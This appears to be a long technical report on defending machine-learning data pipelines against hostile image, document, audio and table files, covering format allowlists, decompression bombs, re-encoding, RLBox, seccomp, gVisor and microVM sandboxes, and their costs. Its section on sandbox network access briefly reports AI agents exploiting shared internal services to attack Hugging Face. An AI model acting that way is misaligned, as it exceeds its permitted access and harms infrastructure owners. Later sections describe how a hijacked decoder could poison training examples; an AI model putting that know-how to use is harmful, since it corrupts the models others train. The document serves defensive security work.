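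Data-processing pipelines may also get too little security attention. SC Media quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who thinks they get almost no scrutiny because companies treat them as plumbing. This is one practitioner's impression, but Hugging Face's history fits it. The company had switched off previews for datasets with scripts because people were abusing them, and the 2026 intruder still found two other ways to misuse the service that produces previews.

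On a training machine, the reference file would have been far more dangerous than the HDF5 files. If a team had loaded the HDF5 files with the same vulnerable loader, the contents of the team's local files would have become training examples, but the attacker would not have seen them unless the team published the processed dataset or a model that had memorised them. The command in the reference file would have run as soon as the loader evaluated the template, whether or not the attacker received a reply.

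## Checking files before use: Pillow's published threat model

Many of the attacks so far used a format or feature that the victims didn't need. Few vLLM users wanted JPEG 2000 video, and Hugging Face's previews didn't need the HDF5 feature that lets a file pull in data from other files on the server. A team can refuse such files before a decoder opens them. Pillow's maintainers have published unusually specific advice on doing this for images.

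Pillow's threat model covers the boundary between untrusted images and Pillow's 40-odd parsers, its about 87 C source files and the C libraries they use. It follows STRIDE, a standard checklist that sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (having no record of what happened), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It lists countermeasures for each threat and ranks ten of them, with sandboxing first. The others reduce the number of hostile files that reach the sandbox.

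### Opening only the formats a dataset needs

Pillow's function for opening images has an argument called formats. If a program sets it to JPEG and PNG, Pillow tries only those two parsers, whatever the file's name or first bytes. This allowlist is safer than a list of banned formats because nobody has to know which parsers are dangerous. For example, few people would have thought to ban IPTC, a news industry format whose parser doesn't look for magic bytes. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pillow package*, a file with no recognisable header could reach this parser and crash the process.

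In February 2026, Pillow's maintainers disclosed that a crafted Photoshop (PSD) file could make Pillow write outside a memory buffer. OSV's *GHSA-cfh3-3jmp-rvhc* (2026) gives a workaround, the `formats` argument of `Image.open`, which limits the file types Pillow will open. The check added in Pillow 12.1.1 did not account for integer overflow, and Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026) describes a second fix. A team that used `formats` to allow only JPEG and PNG files was safe from both flaws.

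An allowlist also helps when no fixed version is available to install. Every Pillow wheel from 11.1.0 onward included a version of OpenJPEG, a JPEG 2000 library, with a heap overflow. OpenJPEG's developers had fixed the flaw in their development code but had not released the fix. A scanner might also have missed the flaw. GitLab (2026) warns that tools matching only CVE numbers can miss two of the serious flaws listed for Pillow 13.0.0, and the security company Corgea's advisory list shows that the OpenJPEG flaw is one of them.

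A pipeline that decodes with OpenCV has to check each file's first bytes itself. If a file is valid in two formats, the check can identify one format while OpenCV decodes the file as the other, so compiling OpenCV without the unwanted decoders is safer.

An allowlist can't exclude the formats that make up the dataset. Pillow 13.0.0, released on 16 October 2026, fixed a flaw in how it makes thumbnails from JPEGs. To save time, Pillow has the JPEG library decode the picture at a half, a quarter or an eighth of its size, and reserves memory for a row of the smaller picture. The library can't shrink lossless JPEGs, a rare variant, so it wrote full-length rows into the short buffer. The advisory reports only a crash, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026). But image pipelines routinely make smaller copies of JPEGs, and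 the reliable remedy was to update Pillow.

### Blocking EPS

An EPS file is a program in PostScript, a language for describing printed pages. To turn one into pixels, Pillow starts a separate program, Ghostscript, which has a long history of flaws that let PostScript code escape Ghostscript's restrictions. The second item on Pillow's list is to block EPS or isolate Ghostscript.

Pillow 13.0.0 also fixed an EPS flaw that inspecting the image would not have caught. Pillow passed the file's name to Ghostscript without checking it, and Ghostscript could treat certain names as instructions. To run commands, an attacker had to influence the stored name and also control a second file on the machine. Pillow's maintainers rated the flaw "moderate" because the attacker had to influence the stored name, but it has a score of 9.2 out of 10 in its CVE record. The lower rating fits a pipeline that replaces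 the names of downloaded files with numbers. A pipeline that unpacks an uploaded archive and keeps the uploader's file names is at greater risk, because the archive could supply both the EPS file and the second file.

GitLab's *Pillow CVE-2026-112900* (2026) shows that Debian 12 and 13 still had no fixed package on 26 October, ten days after the release. For people who relied on those packages, GitLab's workarounds were the main protection: generating the file names, accepting only chosen formats, and removing Ghostscript from machines that don't need it.

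### Decompression bombs

A decompression bomb is a small file that expands to an enormous size when a program opens it. An image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels has 2.5 billion pixels, which take up 7.5 GB when decoded at three bytes each. Pillow's *Limits* implies that Pillow stores each RGB pixel in four bytes, so it would need 10 GB for the same image.

The file can be small because a picture of one colour compresses very well. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3495* records that, in tests of a PDF flaw in Pillow, a 950 KB file expanded to 1 GB, about 1,028 times its size. PNG uses the same compression method, so at that ratio the 7.5 GB image would fit in a PNG of about 7.3 MB. That is roughly twice the size of an ordinary camera photo, so a limit on file size would let it through.

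Pillow therefore compares the width and height in the header with a limit called MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS before it decodes anything. Above the limit it issues a warning and carries on, and above twice the limit it raises an error and refuses the image. Suppose a team sets the limit to 100 million pixels:

| Image | Pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 by 3,000 | 12 million | Opens normally |
| 12,000 by 10,000 | 120 million | Opens with a warning |
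| 50,000 by 50,000 | 2.5 billion | Error |

An image just below the error threshold takes up 800 MB, so 16 workers that each open one need 12.8 GB. Pillow therefore recommends treating the warning as an error. It also advises against setting the limit to None, which disables the check.

The limit works only if every parser applies it at the right moment, and several did not. Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026) added missing checks for fonts, PDFs and one minor image format. For two formats that hold several pictures in a file, Pillow checked only the first picture. With animated PNGs it reserved memory before checking, so a 126-byte file with a stated size of 22,000 by 22,000 pixels made it reserve about 1.9 GB. Pillow advises having the operating system or container cap each worker's memory, which covers all these cases because the cap doesn't depend on the file's stated size.

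### Time limits

A file can also waste processor time without using much memory. One 2026 advisory describes a 512-byte file in XBM, an old format for black-and-white images, that Pillow processed for about six minutes before stopping. Ten thousand copies would take up about 5 MB and use about 1,000 hours of processor time. Another flaw let a crafted EPS file put Pillow into an endless loop.

A size limit doesn't stop these, but it helps when processing time grows faster than file size. The time Pillow took to open a GIF with crafted comments grew with the square of the file's size, so halving the maximum file size would cut the longest delay to a quarter.

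A time limit covers both cases. With a limit of ten seconds per image, each XBM file would take 10 seconds instead of 360. A supervising program has to enforce the limit from outside the decoding process, because a stuck decoder can't reliably stop itself. The supervisor kills the worker, records the file's hash and skips the file when the job restarts.

Pillow also advises logging the hash, detected format and dimensions of every image, and every error from opening one. A training job should log the hash before the worker opens the file, so that the record survives a crash.

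### Removing metadata and re-encoding

Besides pixels, image files often contain metadata such as camera settings, GPS coordinates, comments and a colour profile. By default, Pillow preserves much of this when it opens an image and saves it again. An attacker can use the metadata against software that never decodes the image. For example, if a dataset review website displays a comment without sanitising it, a script in the comment could run in the reviewer's browser.

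Re-encoding means decoding a file, keeping only the pixels and writing a new file. Simply opening and saving an image keeps the old metadata, so Pillow recommends copying the image and deleting the copy's metadata before saving. Deleting the colour profile may shift the colours, so a careful pipeline first converts the pixels to a standard colour space. That conversion uses another C library and should run in the same isolated environment as the decoding.

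Image metadata has also caused memory errors while Pillow was writing the new file. In one 2026 flaw, saving a JPEG with a long colour profile followed by a comment could write up to 64 KB of attacker-chosen bytes past the end of a buffer. Programs that drop the metadata avoid this flaw. Another flaw let a crafted TIFF file copy part of the process's memory into the TIFF that Pillow wrote out, which programs can avoid by saving to JPEG or PNG instead.

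Output format also matters because, since 2013, Pillow had contained an overflow in saving compressed TIFFs to memory, a common step in services that re-encode uploads. The people who reported it crashed the process but could not run code with this flaw alone, according to The Hacker News.

The main limitation of re-encoding, as with img2dataset, is that a machine still has to decode the original files, so that machine must be isolated. A hostile file that takes over the decoder could make it write another hostile file instead of a clean one.

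A team can prevent this by dividing the work between two processes. The isolated process decodes the original, shrinks it and passes on only the raw pixels. A separate process that never sees the original writes the new JPEG. For a 256 by 256 RGB picture, the raw pixels must be exactly 196,608 bytes, so the second process can reject any other length without parsing anything. The attacker can still choose the colours of the pixels, as anyone who supplies a picture can, so re-encoding does not protect against poisoned pictures.

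### Documents, audio and tables

The same approach works for other kinds of data, but the details differ.

**Documents.** Apache Tika is an open-source Java program that extracts text from PDFs and many other documents. In December 2025, Allison (2025) announced a critical flaw in it, *CVE-2025-66516*. A PDF can contain a form written in XML, a text format for structured data. XML lets a document define a placeholder whose content comes from another file or web address, and a crafted form could make Tika fetch that content. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity, and SecurityWeek lists leaked information, requests to other servers, crashes and code execution as typical results of this type of flaw. Java prevents most memory corruption, but this attack works without it, as does the one that uses HDF5's external storage.

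NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail* explains that the December record covers the same flaw as one from August but adds affected packages, including Tika's core. A team that updated only the PDF module in August could therefore still be vulnerable.

A document pipeline can accept only a few file types, limit the number of pages and the expanded size, and disable forms, scripts, attachments and external references. Saving only plain text is the equivalent of re-encoding an image. A stricter version turns each page into a picture and runs text recognition on it, which takes more processor time and introduces recognition errors. Either way, the first parser needs isolation. It also needs limits on images inside documents, because a PDF can contain JPEG 2000 images that an allowlist for separate image files doesn't cover.

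Audio files need limits on duration, sampling rate and number of channels, just as images need a pixel limit. An hour of speech at 16,000 samples a second, with one channel and two bytes per sample, takes 115 MB uncompressed. An hour of audio with eight channels, 192,000 samples a second and four bytes per sample takes about 22 GB, but if it is silent, it can be compressed into a very small file. After these checks, the pipeline decodes the sound and writes plain samples at one fixed rate. Video needs the same limits, plus a limit on the number of frames and an allowlist of codecs.

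A pipeline that reads tables can declare the columns and types it expects and reject everything else, including custom types like the ones that let Arrow files run code. It should also cap the number of rows and the expanded size, and request Arrow's full validation. It can then write the accepted columns to a new Parquet file. Any images in a column have to go through the image checks.

### What each check would have stopped

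Refusing a format also excludes every harmless file in that format. The table shows how the checks would have worked against flaws in Pillow and in the earlier cases.

| Flaw | Check that would have stopped it | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV palette overflow, 2017 | Reject BMP | Few web images |
| libwebp overflow, 2023 | Reject WebP | Every WebP image |
| Samsung image flaw, 2024–2025 | Reject DNG, identified by content | Unprocessed camera photos |
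| vLLM video overflow, 2026 | Reject JPEG 2000 video | Mostly cinema files |
| Pillow PSD flaws, 2026 | Reject PSD | Photoshop files |
| Hugging Face file read, 2026 | Reject HDF5 external storage | Some scientific datasets |
| Pillow thumbnail overflow, 2026 | Reject JPEG | Most photos |

A collection of web photos loses almost nothing from most of these refusals. That is a good reason to rank the allowlist higher than sixth, where Pillow's list puts it, particularly since allowing only JPEG and PNG also blocks EPS. Specialised fields lose more. Satellite images often come as JPEG 2000, so a team that trains on them can't refuse that format.

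Deciding whether to reject WebP is harder. If it made up 5% of LAION-400M, rejecting it would remove about 20 million images, mostly from newer websites. That share is far smaller than the 62% that strict hash checks removed from Conceptual Captions, but few teams would have accepted the loss before September 2023, because only a small circle knew of the WebP flaw until then. A compromise is to convert the less common formats on an isolated machine and let the main pipeline open only the converted files.

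### Why filters against poisoning miss exploit files

Developers often screen training data with statistical filters. One filter might score how well a picture matches its caption. Another might use a trained model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then remove pictures whose numbers are far from those of others with the same label. These filters can catch some poisoned examples, but they are not designed to find exploits, and they run only after the decoder has processed the file.

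Even if the decoder handles an exploit file safely, the decoded image contains little evidence of the exploit for a filter to detect, because the dangerous part is usually in the file's header or compression tables, which decoding discards. An attacker can put the data that triggers the flaw in an ordinary photo of a dog with an accurate caption, and a filter that compares images with captions would give it a good score. Filters that look for groups of similar suspicious examples may also miss an exploit because it can be a single file.

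A filter could look for unusual file structures instead, but harmless files often have them too. It would flag the WhatsApp photos with an empty table marker, although nearly every decoder that Iglovikov and Kosarevsky tested could read them. Specific limits work better where a format has an obvious one. For example, a cap of 100 instructions per DNG file would have stopped the attack on Samsung phones. No such simple limit would have caught the file that exploited libwebp's flaw. A checker would have had to unpack the code lengths and test whether they formed a complete set, which means writing part of a WebP decoder and exposing it to the same untrusted files.

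## Running decoders in a sandbox

Browser developers have long relied on sandboxing because browsers constantly open images, fonts and audio files from untrusted sources. Pillow's maintainers rank sandboxing first among countermeasures.

A browser runs each website's content in a process with few rights over the rest of the computer. This protects the computer but not the website. An attacker who takes over that process with a crafted sound file can read and send the visitor's email if the mail site is running in it (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, 2020). Similarly, an attacker who takes over a decoding worker in a training pipeline can use any storage key the worker holds. Narayan's group, which included Mozilla engineers, built RLBox, a C++ framework that isolates a single library from the program that calls it.

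### How RLBox works

RLBox confines a library to its own region of memory inside the program's process. Firefox's build process now compiles the library's C code to WebAssembly, a low-level format for running untrusted code, then translates it back into C for the ordinary compiler. According to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021), this prevents the library from jumping to unexpected parts of the program or accessing memory outside its region. The library's bugs remain, but a heap overflow overwrites only the library's own memory.

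A sandbox is not enough by itself, because Firefox acts on what the library returns. Suppose Firefox reserves 2.4 million bytes for a picture with 800 rows of 3,000 bytes. The JPEG library, libjpeg, returns the number of the row it has reached, and Firefox multiplies that number by 3,000 to find where the row belongs. If an attacker controls libjpeg and returns row 5,000, Firefox itself will write millions of bytes past the end of its buffer.

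RLBox therefore marks every value that comes out of the library as tainted. A program that uses a tainted value in a risky way won't compile until a developer writes a validator, a short function that checks the value. In the example, the validator would require the row's starting position to be between 0 and 2,397,000, which leaves room for one full row. Another thread of the library could change the row number between the check and Firefox's use of it, so RLBox has functions that copy a value into Firefox's own memory before checking it. Pixels need no validator, because every byte is a valid brightness.

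RLBox automatically checks that any address from the library lies inside the library's region. It also stops developers from passing Firefox's own addresses to the library, because those addresses would help an attacker bypass ASLR.

The group needed 35 different validators, each only a few lines long, for six libraries, and averaged a little over two days per library. Before they had RLBox, they made many mistakes doing the same work, and found some of them only when RLBox flagged them. The protection still depends on developers writing correct validators, which the group found the hardest part because developers must know what each value is supposed to mean.

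### Measured costs and present use

The 2020 prototype sandboxed libjpeg and libpng for images, libvpx and libtheora for video, libvorbis for audio and zlib for decompression. The group compared two ways to isolate each library. One kept it inside the Firefox process using Google's Native Client, a predecessor of WebAssembly, and the other moved it to a separate process with restricted rights.

| Measure | Isolated within the process | Separate process |
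|---|---|---|
| Page load time | +3% | +13% |
| Peak memory | +25% | +18% |
| Decoding time, most JPEGs | +23% to 32% | Up to +41% |
| Decoding time, PNGs | +2% to 49% | Up to +15% |
| Decoding time, highly compressed JPEGs | About +80% | About +140% |
| Creating a sandbox | 1 ms | 2 ms |

The overhead looks high for highly compressed JPEGs because they take only about 0.65 milliseconds to decode. Firefox calls libjpeg repeatedly as data arrives from the network, and each call into a sandbox takes at least ten times as long as an ordinary one. A training pipeline already has the whole file, so it can pass the file to the sandbox once and get back the decoded image. The group's test of a small stand-alone JPEG program, which ran about 22% slower with an isolated libjpeg, is a closer guide to the slowdown in a pipeline. The separate-process figures somewhat understate the overhead, because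 that version had a processor core to itself.

WebAssembly was slower than Native Client at the time, adding 85% to the running time of the font library Graphite. Mozilla introduced RLBox to Firefox with Graphite in 2020, and Firefox 95 brought RLBox to all supported platforms in December 2021. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* now lists six libraries: Graphite and woff2 for fonts, Ogg and SoundTouch for audio, Hunspell for spelling and Expat for XML.

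None of the six decodes images, although the prototype covered JPEG and PNG. After the libwebp flaw became public in 2023, someone asked in deian's thread *Libraries/components to sandbox using RLBox* on Mozilla's bug tracker whether RLBox protected Firefox from it. A developer answered that libwebp was not isolated and thought performance might be why. Mozilla had said in 2021 that some components were too performance-sensitive, or shared too much memory with the rest of the program, to suit this method.

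Since version 147, Firefox has been able to decode untrusted images, such as website icons, in a separate sandboxed process instead of its main one. Moving its image decoders in general to a design that allows this is still an open task, according to jya's *Transition the various image decoders into the media stack*.

The 2020 measurements show that isolating an image decoder causes an acceptable slowdown, but even Mozilla, which helped invent the method, has not applied it to the decoders that matter most here. Before a Python team could use it, someone would have to rebuild each decoder and write its validators. Running the decoder in a separate process requires no changes to the decoder, so it is more practical for most training pipelines.

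### Processes, containers, gVisor and microVMs

To open files, use the network or obtain memory, a program must make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux kernel is a huge C program with its own flaws, so an attacker who controls a decoder may try to attack the kernel next. Sandboxes differ in which system calls they allow and which kernel handles them.

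The Linux feature seccomp lets a process permanently give up system calls. Once a decoder has loaded its libraries, it needs few system calls beyond those for reading input, writing output, obtaining memory and exiting. If it gives up the rest, an attacker who takes it over is limited to the same calls, but can still attack the kernel code behind them and use anything the process already had in memory or had already opened. *Sandlock* (2026) combines seccomp with Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a process can open. Neither requires administrator rights. In one of its tests, any overhead from the filter was too small to measure.

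A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network on a machine, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, on shayon.dev, gives the example of a flaw in how the kernel handles network packets, which would affect every container on the host.

gVisor, an open-source project, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The substitute is a Go program that answers the sandboxed program's system calls, mostly by itself, and makes a narrower set of calls to the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Firecracker, a program from Amazon that runs microVMs, is a common choice. An attacker inside a microVM can take over the Linux kernel there and still has to break out of the virtual machine.

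In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran the same small Python program 100 times in each of five products for executing AI-written code and recorded the system calls that reached the host. The table shows the results for three of the products.

| Sandbox | Kernel that answers the program | Different system calls reaching the host | System calls its filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
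| Container (runc) | The host's | 62 | No filter in the tested product |
| gVisor | gVisor's own | 41 | 84 |
| Firecracker microVM | A separate Linux kernel | 13 | 55 |

They also checked 14 kernel features that attackers have used to gain control of machines. A program could reach 11 of them from the container, seven from Firecracker and five from gVisor. A feature reached inside a microVM normally belongs to the microVM's own kernel, so gVisor's lower count doesn't show that it is safer than Firecracker.

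The measurements concern sandboxes that must run any program a model writes. A decoder does one job, so it can run under a much tighter system call filter. A plain process limited to a dozen system calls may well expose less of the host kernel than a default container does, and the two are easy to combine. A reasonable arrangement is to start a filtered process for each batch of files, inside a gVisor sandbox or microVM that keeps running across many batches.

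Sandboxes need updates too. The developers of one product had not changed the Firecracker release in its self-hosted version for 399 days. Teams had the same problem with copies of libwebp bundled in Python packages.

Strong isolation also does little good if the sandboxed code can reach a vulnerable service. The Stack reports that an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a 2026 conference that microVMs were clearly better than containers or gVisor for running AI agents. But the agents that later attacked Hugging Face didn't need a direct internet connection. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access was not enough when workloads could exploit shared internal services that had their own access. A decoder doesn't need to contact any service, so its sandbox can block access to all of them.

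### A pipeline that never trains on original files

These parts fit together into a pipeline with two main stages, decoding and training, and a small checker between them.

1. A downloader saves each file under a generated name and records its hash. It has internet access but never parses an image.
2. A launcher copies a batch of files into a decoding worker's input folder. The worker can read this folder and its own software, and can write only to one output file of fixed size. It has no credentials, no outbound network and a read-only file system, and the launcher kills it if it exceeds its memory or time limit.
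3. The worker decodes each image, shrinks it and writes the pixels to the output file.
4. The checker confirms that the output has exactly the right size and copies it to the training storage. Only the checker has a key that can write there.
5. The training job reads the arrays. It has no access to the original files and doesn't need the decoders that opened them.

The block on outbound network access must also cover the cloud provider's metadata service, from which the Hugging Face intruder got a node's keys. Starting the worker with an empty environment is safer than removing known secrets one at a time, since somebody will eventually add a new secret and forget to remove it.

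The decoder's output format should be as simple as possible. For 1,000 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, the file can begin with 1,000 status bytes, one per picture, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. The pixels follow, at 196,608 bytes per picture, so the file is always 196,609,000 bytes long. The checker discards the batch if the file has any other length or if a status byte has a value other than 0 or 1. The file doesn't include the width and height because the checker already knows them.

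That last choice prevents a mistake that experienced developers have made. prodigysml555's *RemoteImageHolder ChromaSubsampling Mismatch OOB Heap Read* describes a 2026 Firefox flaw in which the receiving process checked a decoded video frame using one size field and then copied it using another. A hijacked decoder could make the two fields disagree, causing the receiver to read past the end of its buffer. A checker that takes every size from its own settings avoids this because it doesn't rely on sizes supplied by the worker.

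Formats such as PNG are a poor choice for a sandboxed decoder's output because the receiver needs another decoder to read them. The first draft of Firefox's separate process for website icons returned PNGs from the sandbox. In *Initial RemoteImageProtocolHandler work*, tschuster planned to replace them with a simple raw format because PNG is still complex and the main process shouldn't trust what it receives. The same design works in Python. info-beamer's *An updated approach to content sandboxing* describes a service whose sandboxed decoder returns a plain stream of pixels that Pillow can import without parsing. The company tested it on thousands of existing files and saw no difference in server load.

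Python's standard tools for passing objects between processes use pickle, and PyTorch's DataLoader uses these tools to collect batches from its workers. An attacker who takes over an ordinary DataLoader worker could send the training process a pickle that runs code there, so separating the two processes would give little protection. The worker should return bytes through a file or a block of shared memory, and the receiver should never unpickle anything from the worker.

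Text varies in size, so a document worker can write its length in bytes and then the text itself. The checker caps the length, compares it with the file size and rejects text that is not valid Unicode. Audio becomes plain samples at one rate, cut or padded to a fixed duration, and video becomes a fixed number of frames.

These measures protect the training job only if every file is decoded in the sandbox. WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, decodes web content in a restricted process, but Tarbinian (2026), in *Untrusted image bytes reach ImageIO codec dispatch in UIProcess*, reported that icons from browser extensions reached a decoder in a more privileged process. Files can bypass a training team's sandbox in many similar ways. A researcher may inspect a strange image in a notebook on a machine that holds the team's cloud keys, or a review website may make thumbnails from the original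 files. Storing the originals where only the launcher can read them prevents most of these bypasses.

### One malicious file

Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain and serves a crafted WebP image to a pipeline whose workers still have an old libwebp. The downloader saves it as bytes and nothing happens. The launcher puts it in a batch with 999 ordinary pictures. The worker has decoded 400 of them when it reaches the crafted file, and the attacker's code begins to run. (This assumes an exploit that works on the first attempt.)

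The attacker's code can read the worker's environment variables, but unlike those in which the Hugging Face intruder found a production credential, these contain no keys. It can't connect to the metadata service, to another machine or to the attacker. It can't install anything, because the file system is read-only. If the seccomp filter forbids starting programs, it can't open a shell. When the worker finishes the batch or reaches its time limit, the launcher ends the process, which also stops the attacker's code.

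However, the attacker controls the output file. They can replace the pixels of all 1,000 pictures, including the 400 that the worker had already decoded, and the checker will accept the result because its length is correct. They can also mark good pictures as failures, which removes them from the dataset, or copy the contents of other pictures in the batch into the output. Copying is harmless if the batch contains only public web images, but it leaks private data if the batch contains any and somebody later publishes the arrays. The same worker should therefore never process both public images and private data.

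Narayan's group judged that an attacker who controls an image decoder "could at worst change how images display". That is a nuisance in a browser, but a training pipeline feeds the decoded pixels to the model, and one malicious file that takes over a worker can poison up to 1,000 examples.

These examples would be less useful to the attacker than chosen ones. The captions in a random batch have little in common, unlike those Carlini's group selected, and the attacker can't see them if the launcher keeps them outside the sandbox. The attacker could still look for pictures of a certain kind, but would have to recognise them within the time limit. Planting a visible trigger in all 1,000 pictures is easier, but the attacker doesn't control the captions, so the model has no consistent wrong answer to associate with the trigger.

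A team can catch large-scale falsification by decoding some pictures twice. After a batch of 1,000 finishes, the checker sends ten randomly chosen files to a different worker with the same software, which should normally produce identical bytes. If an attacker changed every picture, all ten will differ. If they changed only ten, the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one. The second decoding adds about 1% to the work. The check doesn't help against an attacker who changes only their own picture, but they could have achieved the same result by uploading a different one.

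The file may instead attack the kernel through the few remaining system calls. In a plain process or a container, a successful attack would give the attacker control of the whole machine, including any keys the launcher and the checker keep there. This is the main reason to put workers inside gVisor or a microVM and to run the checker on another machine.

### The cost for a billion images

Suppose a team has a billion modest-sized web images, and each takes 5 milliseconds to decode on one processor core. Decoding them all takes 5 million core-seconds, or about 1,390 core-hours. A sandbox that slows decoding by 20%, close to the 22% in the stand-alone JPEG test, adds about 280 core-hours.

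Starting a sandbox can take far more compute than running it. If each of a billion files gets a fresh process that takes 20 milliseconds to start, the starts add about 5,560 core-hours, four times as much as the decoding. If each process handles 1,000 files, the starts add about 5.6 core-hours.

Stronger sandboxes usually take longer to start, though published figures vary widely. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) measured over 150 milliseconds for a fresh Firecracker microVM. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about the competing product Edera, measured 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, 0.68 for gVisor and 0.57 for Docker containers. Its Firecracker test also included software for managing containers, which probably explains much of the gap between the two Firecracker figures. The table applies these figures to a billion images, assuming each start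 keeps one core busy throughout.

| What starts | Time per start | Core-hours, one start per image | Core-hours, one start per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBox sandbox within a process | 1 ms | 280 | 0.3 |
| New process (assumed) | 20 ms | 5,560 | 5.6 |
| Firecracker microVM alone | 150 ms | 41,700 | 42 |
| Docker container | 570 ms | 158,000 | 158 |
| gVisor container | 680 ms | 189,000 | 189 |
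| Firecracker with container software | 2.4 s | 667,000 | 667 |

With batches of 1,000, every option except the last adds less than 15% to the decoding time. Without batches, the overhead makes up most of the total time for every option except the RLBox sandbox.

The program inside the sandbox also takes time to start. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) cites an earlier study in which starting a heavy runtime such as Node.js, which runs JavaScript, added much more overhead than starting the sandbox around it. Python with its imaging libraries is probably similar. At 200 milliseconds per start, starting a new Python process for each of a billion images would take about 55,600 core-hours.

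Some systems avoid this by saving a sandbox that has already started and restoring copies of it. *Dandelion* found that one machine could restore at most 120 Firecracker microVMs a second. At that rate, restoring a billion would take 96 days. *Nanvix* (2026) redesigned the virtual machine and reached a median start time of 3.5 milliseconds in its fastest configuration. A Python program can also load its libraries once and then copy itself for each batch. This is quick, but all the copies have the same memory addresses, which weakens ASLR.

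Once a sandbox is running, it should slow a decoder only slightly, because a decoder spends most of its time computing and makes few system calls. gVisor (2021) published figures from the Chinese payments company Ant, where 70% of applications lost less than 1% of their performance and another 25% lost less than 3%. Ant had tuned gVisor first, and its applications were business services, so an image decoder might lose more or less.

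At an assumed five cents per core-hour, the 20% slowdown costs $14, and starting a new process for each image, at 20 milliseconds per start, costs about $280. A team that prepares its data once and then spends far more on training could afford a new process for each image. Batching matters more when a job decodes the images again on every pass through the data while GPUs wait, or when each start takes hundreds of milliseconds.

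### What batching gives up

If each image is decoded in its own process, an attacker who takes over a worker controls only the image they supplied. If a worker decodes images in batches, the attacker also controls the rest of the batch. If the worker also stays alive between batches, the attacker may control everything it decodes until it is restarted, so a worker should exit after each batch.

A crash also takes more compute to recover from when files share a process. If one file in 100,000 crashes the decoder and each batch has 1,000 files, about 1% of batches fail, or 10,000 out of a million. The launcher can rerun the files in those batches, each in its own process. At 25 milliseconds per file, rerunning these 10 million files takes about 69 core-hours. It also identifies the file that caused each crash, which the team can keep for investigation.

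Firefox's way of sharing sandboxes suggests how to group files into batches. Narayan's group found that giving each image its own sandbox used too many resources, so their prototype created one for each combination of library, website and content type within a browser process. A malicious image could then affect only other images from the same site.

A pipeline can group files by the domain they came from and decode each group in its own process. Starting a process for each of LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains, at 20 milliseconds each, would take about 31 core-hours, compared with about 570 for decoding the images at 5 milliseconds each. An attacker who has bought an expired domain already chooses every picture on it, so taking over that domain's process gains them almost nothing. Photo-sharing sites are the exception, since one domain holds pictures from many people, so the team might use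 small batches or a process per file for those. Grouping also puts similar pictures next to each other, so the pipeline has to shuffle them again before training.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has described parts of its own isolation, mostly for code that its models write. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) says that the company now requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that execute model-generated or otherwise untrusted code, and for "software that could be compromised while processing model outputs." The same reasoning applies to a decoder that processes strangers' pictures, but the post doesn't mention decoding training data.

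The company's later technical report on the Hugging Face incident adds that high-risk or untrusted model code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Separate controls at the sandbox and across the cluster limit the code's network access, so that a mistake in either one doesn't give the code outside access. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes blocking outbound connections to unapproved destinations and using gVisor for some higher-risk tasks.

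None of these three documents explains how OpenAI opens the images, videos and documents it trains on. An outsider can't tell whether the decoding workers hold credentials, whether they can reach the internet, or whether the training jobs read original files. The published rules may already cover data processing, since a crafted image that takes over a decoder can run untrusted code. But a team that applies a sandboxing rule only to programs meant to execute code would leave out its image decoders.

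## Safer decoders and automated bug-finding

A sandbox limits the damage from a flaw in a decoder but leaves the flaw in place. Developers can reduce the number of flaws by rewriting the decoder in a memory-safe language, or by finding and fixing bugs in the existing C code. Browser developers have taken the first approach with PNG decoders. Since 2025, AI systems have made searching for bugs much faster for both attackers and defenders.

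### How Rust stops a heap overflow

Rust compiles to fast machine code, as C does, but it checks how a program uses memory. In the invented image format, the header gave 100 rows but the data unpacked to 120. A Rust decoder stores the length of the 30,000-byte buffer along with its address. It compares the write position with that length and stops with an error when it tries to write past the end, so the extra 6,000 bytes never reach the neighbouring memory. PyO3, the usual tool for calling Rust from Python, turns that error into a Python exception, so a worker can skip the file instead of crashing.

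The same check also limits the damage from arithmetic errors. In the earlier example of a 40,000 by 40,000 image, an integer overflow made the buffer far too small. A Rust program can stop at the faulty multiplication if its developers turn on overflow checks, which are off by default in finished programs. Without them, the decoder still gets a buffer that is too small, but the program stops at the first write past the end. Rust's compiler also rejects ordinary code that might free the same memory twice, the mistake behind one of the OpenCV flaws that the Maryland group exploited.

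Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the Linux desktop GNOME, argues in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026) that more care is not enough, because writing secure C and C++ is too hard even for experienced developers. The libwebp flaw fits this view, since the library's developers had written a correct check but put it a few lines too late.

### Flaws that remain in safe languages

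Memory safety does not help when a program does the wrong thing without touching memory it shouldn't. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of flaws that its AI models have found in open-source software, and several are in Java and Rust projects:

- A crafted archive could make junrar, a Java library that unpacks RAR files, write files wherever the attacker chose.
- Some messages escaped the size limit in Jetty, a Java web server, and could use up its memory.
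- gitoxide, a Rust version of the code-management tool Git, could run an attacker's commands when a user updated part of a malicious repository.

Dataset loading would still have weak points if its parsers were written in Rust. A Rust image decoder would still need a pixel limit, and a Rust HDF5 reader would still have to refuse external storage. Image-scaling attacks would work just as well.

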